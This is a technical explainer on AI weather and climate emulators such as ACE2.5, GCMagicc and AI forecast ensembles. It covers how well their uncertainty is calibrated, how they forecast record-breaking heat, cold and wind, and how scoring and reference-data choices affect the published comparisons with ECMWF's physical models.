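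They made nine forecasts from each of 52 starting dates in 2020. From the third day on, the spread was within 4% of the error for every quantity they tested. But without the score for patterns, the spread-skill ratio fell to between 0.75 and 0.89 by day 15. A version with 800 million weights instead of 46 million had ratios of 0.69–0.88 over the first five days, probably because it had learned accidental details of its training data.

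The forecasts for 2020 hardly test a change of climate, because the researchers left that year out of the training data but included 2019 and 2021. As with the El Niño networks' aleatoric estimate, training matched the forecasts' spread only to errors in familiar conditions, not in hotter weather.

Good calibration over days did not carry over to years, even in the observed climate. McGibbon and colleagues ran ACE2.5 three times from 1940 to 2025 with observed sea temperatures. It followed the warming closely, with an error of 0.05 °C in global temperature over 1940–2020. If the spread among the runs were also right, ERA5's annual temperature would exceed that of all three runs in about a quarter of the years. It did so much more often, although most of those years were in the training data. The researchers say more work is needed before anyone can interpret the spread as climate uncertainty.

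A daily test can miss this problem, as the earlier formula for averaging slide-tile errors shows. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the standard deviation of their annual average is 0.05 °C when the days are independent, but 0.32 °C when any two days have a correlation of 0.1. Two emulators can therefore have the same daily spread but very different annual spreads, and a 15-day forecast is too short to distinguish them.

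### When carbon dioxide and the ocean disagree

McGibbon and colleagues ran ACE2.5 for 1,000 years with the average conditions of 1991–2020 repeating every year, and it did not drift, which shows that the emulator is stable. They did not test it in a climate warmer than the observed one, so the run does not show whether its spread would be right after further warming.

The most relevant test separated carbon dioxide from sea surface temperature, two inputs that had risen together in the training data. The researchers repeated the runs from 1940 but kept carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the sea surface warmed as observed. The global warming trend for 1980–2019 fell to about half of ERA5's. That drop is too large to be physical, because a warmer ocean should warm the land even if carbon dioxide stays the same. The network had apparently learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut for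 predicting land temperature.

ACE2.5's predecessor has the same fault, although it was trained differently and doesn't use random noise. Several networks could therefore give the same wrong answer, as with the mark on the portable X-rays. The researchers advise against using ACE2.5 with combinations of carbon dioxide and sea temperature far from the historical record. Both will rise as the climate warms, but not necessarily in the same proportion as before.

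### Holding out whole families

A test that leaves out one climate model at a time can still be too easy, because many climate models share code. An emulator trained on a close relative of the excluded model may do better than it would on an independently built one. A stricter test leaves out the whole family of related models.

*GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test for GCMagicc, an emulator trained on 32 climate models and ERA5. The emulator generates monthly maps of ten quantities, such as temperature, rainfall and wind. For the test, the researchers retrain a special version of it for each climate model, using only that model's simulation of the past.

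Researchers can also set the width of an interval by leaving out each family of climate models in turn, recording the emulator's error on it and applying the conformal rule to these errors. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine errors. Thirty-two climate models would be plenty if they were independent, but if they belonged to only eight families, there would be only eight independent errors and the interval would be infinitely wide. The rule also requires the real climate to be a random draw from the same families, which it is not, since all climate models may share some faults.

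GCMagicc handles the three sources of uncertainty separately. The user chooses the emissions path, and random draws provide natural variability. To represent differences between climate models, the network receives a label for the model it should imitate. The overall range of warming comes from MAGICC, a much simpler physical model whose many versions roughly match the range that the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers likely. The method projects 2.3–4.0 °C of warming under current policies and 1.5–3.3 °C if countries keep their Paris Agreement pledges.

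The warming range is therefore an input, so its agreement with the IPCC's range isn't evidence that the network's own spread is calibrated. The two ranges also differ by up to 0.46 °C at their ends in some scenarios. To test the network on stronger warming, the researchers trained another version without the highest-emissions scenario. They haven't tested combinations of influences unlike those in the training data, such as attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

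Meinshausen and colleagues also used GCMagicc to study the severe drought in Iran in 2025. The median probability of a drought at least that severe was 29% with human influence on the climate and zero without it. They measured drought with an index that accumulates rainfall and evaporation over 48 months, so the result depends on how much the simulated climate varies from year to year. They acknowledge that GCMagicc doesn't yet reproduce such slow variations as well as full climate models do. If the simulated variations are too weak, long natural droughts would be rarer in the simulations than in reality, and the true probability without human influence could be above zero.

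## AI weather ensembles and record-breaking extremes

Warming already exposes forecasting networks to weather outside their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that record-breaking heat over land now occurs several times more often than it would in a stable climate. Forecasts of these records can be checked against observations within days, unlike projections for 2100. But the networks in this section are weather models that start from the observed state of the atmosphere and forecast at most ten days ahead, so tests of them provide only indirect evidence about climate projections.

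### Single forecasts of record weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four give a single forecast with no uncertainty estimate. The researchers first posted the work in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

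The study identified the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each grid cell and calendar month in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017, then collected all the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These aren't independent events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

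Over all land data for 2020, the networks generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On the record-breaking cases, HRES did better at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated their strength, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, so averaging their forecasts would probably have removed little of the error.

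Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap. They told Physics World that they are now testing probabilistic AI models in the same way.

### How selection makes a perfect forecast look too low

Two replies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, one by Van Velthoven and colleagues and the other, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues. Both argue that the test penalised the networks for doing what they were trained to do. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of all the ways the weather could develop, which is rarely extreme.

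Suppose the possible temperatures for a certain kind of day follow a normal distribution with a mean μ of 38 °C and a standard deviation σ of 2 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. If a researcher scores only the days that end up above a threshold u, the average temperature on those days is

μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (u − μ) / σ,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. With an old record of 40 °C, the results are:

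| Days scored | Share of all days | Average temperature | Average error of the perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | −3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | −6.6 °C |

The forecast is the same in every row, but it looks worse as the threshold rises. Its error grows by 1.7 to 1.8 °C for every 2 °C increase in the threshold, so steady growth like that in the 2025 preprint can occur without a cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that real data mix many places and weather situations, so the observed curve may not follow this pattern exactly.

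Scoring only record days also rewards exaggeration. A model that forecast 41.1 °C for every such day would have a typical error of 0.9 °C on the record days, compared with 3.2 °C for the perfect forecast. Over all days, its error would be 3.7 °C instead of 2 °C. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

### Why HRES did better on record days

Selection explains why the networks' forecasts looked too low, but not why HRES beat them. The lack of smoothing towards the average in a single physical run, which Wessel and colleagues argue gives HRES an advantage on record days, can't be the whole explanation. An ideal physical run would be a random draw from the same bell curve, independent of what happens. On the record days in the example, its forecasts would also average 38 °C, and its typical error would be 3.8 °C, larger than that of the perfect average.

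HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may forecast extremes too often, contain information that the networks lack, or benefit from the data used to check it. The networks' forecasts may also be flatter than the true average. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out the forecaster's dilemma by selecting cases in which the forecast, not the observation, broke a record, and HRES still did better.

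*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested HRES and three networks on the weather of 2022. Its authors include the first author of the original study. HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while the networks forecast 0.4 to 0.6 times as many. HRES missed 47% of the heat records and the networks missed 70–82%, but 65% of HRES's heat-record forecasts were false alarms, compared with 29–50% for the networks. For wind, HRES forecast about the right number of records but missed 62% of those that occurred, while the networks missed 90–96%.

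The ranking depended on how the researchers weighed these mistakes. HRES generally did best when they scored only records that occurred. At longer ranges, it did worst on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When the researchers separated calibration from the ability to tell likely records from unlikely ones, they found that all four models contained roughly the same information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings after all the forecasts received the same statistical correction.

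The choice of reference data also matters. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues checked the networks against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, checking all the models against the same data. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of records identified in ERA5.

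| | Heat, checked against ERA5 | Heat, checked against ECMWF analysis | Wind, checked against ERA5 | Wind, checked against ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

Changing the reference data reverses the ranking for heat records, but HRES had the smallest error for wind records with either reference dataset, so the original finding is stronger for wind. Zhang and colleagues had earlier compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's analysis, using that analysis for all of them, and HRES still did better.

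### Scoring every day

A fairer test includes every day, whether or not it broke a record, and scores probability forecasts. Both replies use the Brier score for the probability of a record. They also use a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only temperatures beyond the old record. To calculate it for heat, researchers first replace every forecast and observed temperature below the record with the record itself.

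Suppose the record is 40 °C and three ensemble members forecast 38, 41 and 43 °C. For scoring, the first is raised to 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the ensemble scores 0.67. If it reaches only 37 °C, the ensemble scores 0.33, a penalty for the false alarm. An ensemble with all its members below 40 °C would score 3 at 43 °C and 0 at 37 °C. If records on such days always reach 43 °C, the ensemble that forecasts no record has the better (lower) average score only when fewer than one day in eight brings a record. Exaggerating the danger therefore worsens the average score in the long run.

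### Fewer missed heat records

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 (64 members) and WeatherGen (56 members), on heat over land in 2022. They compared them with ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble, the IFS ensemble, at ranges from 12 hours to five days. Weather services usually correct such an ensemble before issuing a forecast, so the comparison also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to 2018 and 2019. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. They treated ECMWF's analysis as the truth.

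| | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Total probability given to records, relative to the number that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 39–45% | – | 68% |
| Corrected IFS ensemble | 9–16% | 14% | 139% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 103% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 105% |

The share of records above every ensemble member is also calculated only from record days, so ensembles that exaggerate extremes do better on it. The corrected IFS ensemble had the lowest share but gave records far too high a probability. The Brier score and the last column are better evidence for the AI ensembles because they also account for false alarms.

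As 19 July 2022 approached, the IFS ensemble's forecasts for London settled at temperatures that were too low. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, all 50 members were below the observed temperature, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it. The AI ensembles' early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

Both AI ensembles had better Brier scores for records than the IFS ensemble in every region. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's improvement was largest in Asia, at over 30%. Its improvement was 9–12% in Australia and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, where WeatherGen's was 1–2%.

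### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two, five, seven and ten days. The four were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen. They took records from 1979–2021, used ERA5 as ground truth and worked on a coarser grid than the heat study.

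Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' CRPS beyond the record was 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble's for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, it was 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold. Three of the AI ensembles were also 16–19% better for wind at two days, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse and stayed worse at longer ranges.

The researchers then raised the threshold in steps of half a standard deviation of the local monthly maximum across the historical years. At two standard deviations above the heat record, the AI ensembles' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to 55–62%. In ten-day wind forecasts, however, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell about 5% behind the IFS ensemble at two standard deviations above the record.

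The AI ensembles' large advantage for extreme heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 heat cases went that far beyond the old record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. For most of the AI ensembles, the gain came from days that stayed below the threshold, when the IFS ensemble produced too many false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's. For cold that went beyond the old record by the same margin, by contrast, all four AI ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on the days that crossed the threshold.

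### Calibrated, or only better than a rival

All four AI ensembles outperformed the IFS ensemble on heat two standard deviations above the record, but none matched the observed frequency of these events. The IFS ensemble gave them 8.3 times as much total probability as their frequency warranted, compared with 2.2 times for U-Cast and 2.5 times for GenCast-mini. ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 gave them about two-thirds of the warranted probability. For wind two standard deviations above the record, forecast ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 gave more than five times the warranted probability.

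Wessel and colleagues provide better evidence of calibration. The probabilities that the AI ensembles gave to heat records added up to roughly the number of records that occurred, and their forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed a threshold were also reliable. But this result depends on treating ECMWF's analysis as the truth. That analysis has 795,818 heat-record cases for 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When the forecasts were checked against ERA5, both AI ensembles had far too little spread overall, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

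The operational AI ensembles had been tuned to ECMWF's analysis. An earlier version of WeatherGen's model, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020: it did well against ERA5 but badly against the analysis. A network can therefore look calibrated partly because it has learned the peculiarities of the data used to check it. The coarser study has the same weakness, because three of its four networks were trained on ERA5. Against ECMWF's analysis, these three generally did worse than the IFS ensemble at temperatures just above the old heat record, although most of them did better at temperatures further above it.

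Station measurements are a more independent check, although both data sets use them. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, so its advantage doesn't come only from the choice of reference data. But 50–52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. Some of these misses occur because a grid cell can't reproduce all the local conditions at a station.

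### Adding noise to a single forecast

Researchers can also make an ensemble from a network that gives only one forecast. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) ran three networks (FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO) 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. They varied these conditions with two kinds of smooth random noise and two methods that use the network itself to find changes that grow quickly.

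They tested the ensembles on the weather of August 2022 and reported separate results for the floods in Pakistan and the heatwave in China. An event counted as extreme if it exceeded the local 99th percentile for 1990–2020, which is a lower threshold than a record. Their main score is 2 × AUC − 1, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing.

One day ahead, GraphCast with random noise scored 0.94 for the heat in China, close to the 0.96 of an AI ensemble that ECMWF had trained to give probabilities. Rain was harder to predict, with GraphCast scoring at most 0.86 for Pakistan one day ahead and SFNO scoring below 0.44 at all forecast ranges. All the perturbation methods improved on the single forecasts, but across the global tests the choice of network mattered much more than the choice of method.

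This score measures ranking, not calibration, and the spread over Pakistan was slightly too small. All 50 runs also use the same weights, so their spread reflects uncertainty about today's weather but not gaps in what the network learned.

### From a local record to a warmer world

A local record is a smaller distribution shift for a network trained on weather from the whole world. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in Britain in 2022, but such a network has learned from many days that hot elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Both replies also define records by month, so a record for January may be an ordinary temperature for April.

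Most of the records were also broken by small margins. Of the 5,129 heat cases in the coarser study, 610 exceeded the old record by more than one standard deviation and 28 by more than two. The networks' training data ended between 2018 and 2021, so the test year came at most four years later.

Several degrees of warming would be a different kind of shift. Suppose a place's highest July temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and follows a normal distribution. The record over 43 years would typically be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Warming of 3 °C would raise the average by two standard deviations, and July's highest temperature would then exceed the old record in roughly four years out of ten. Sea temperatures, soil moisture and humidity would change at the same time, and the hottest regions would have conditions that no place has today.

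A weather forecast also starts from new observations each time, which limits how far its errors can grow. A climate emulator has to run for decades without such corrections, and ACE2.5's spread matched its errors over days but not over years. The replies are therefore good evidence that AI ensembles don't fail as soon as temperatures pass a local record, but weak evidence about their uncertainty estimates in a much warmer climate. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation. They suggest retraining the networks without extreme events in the training data, or testing forecasts on large sets of climate simulations that include events nobody has observed.
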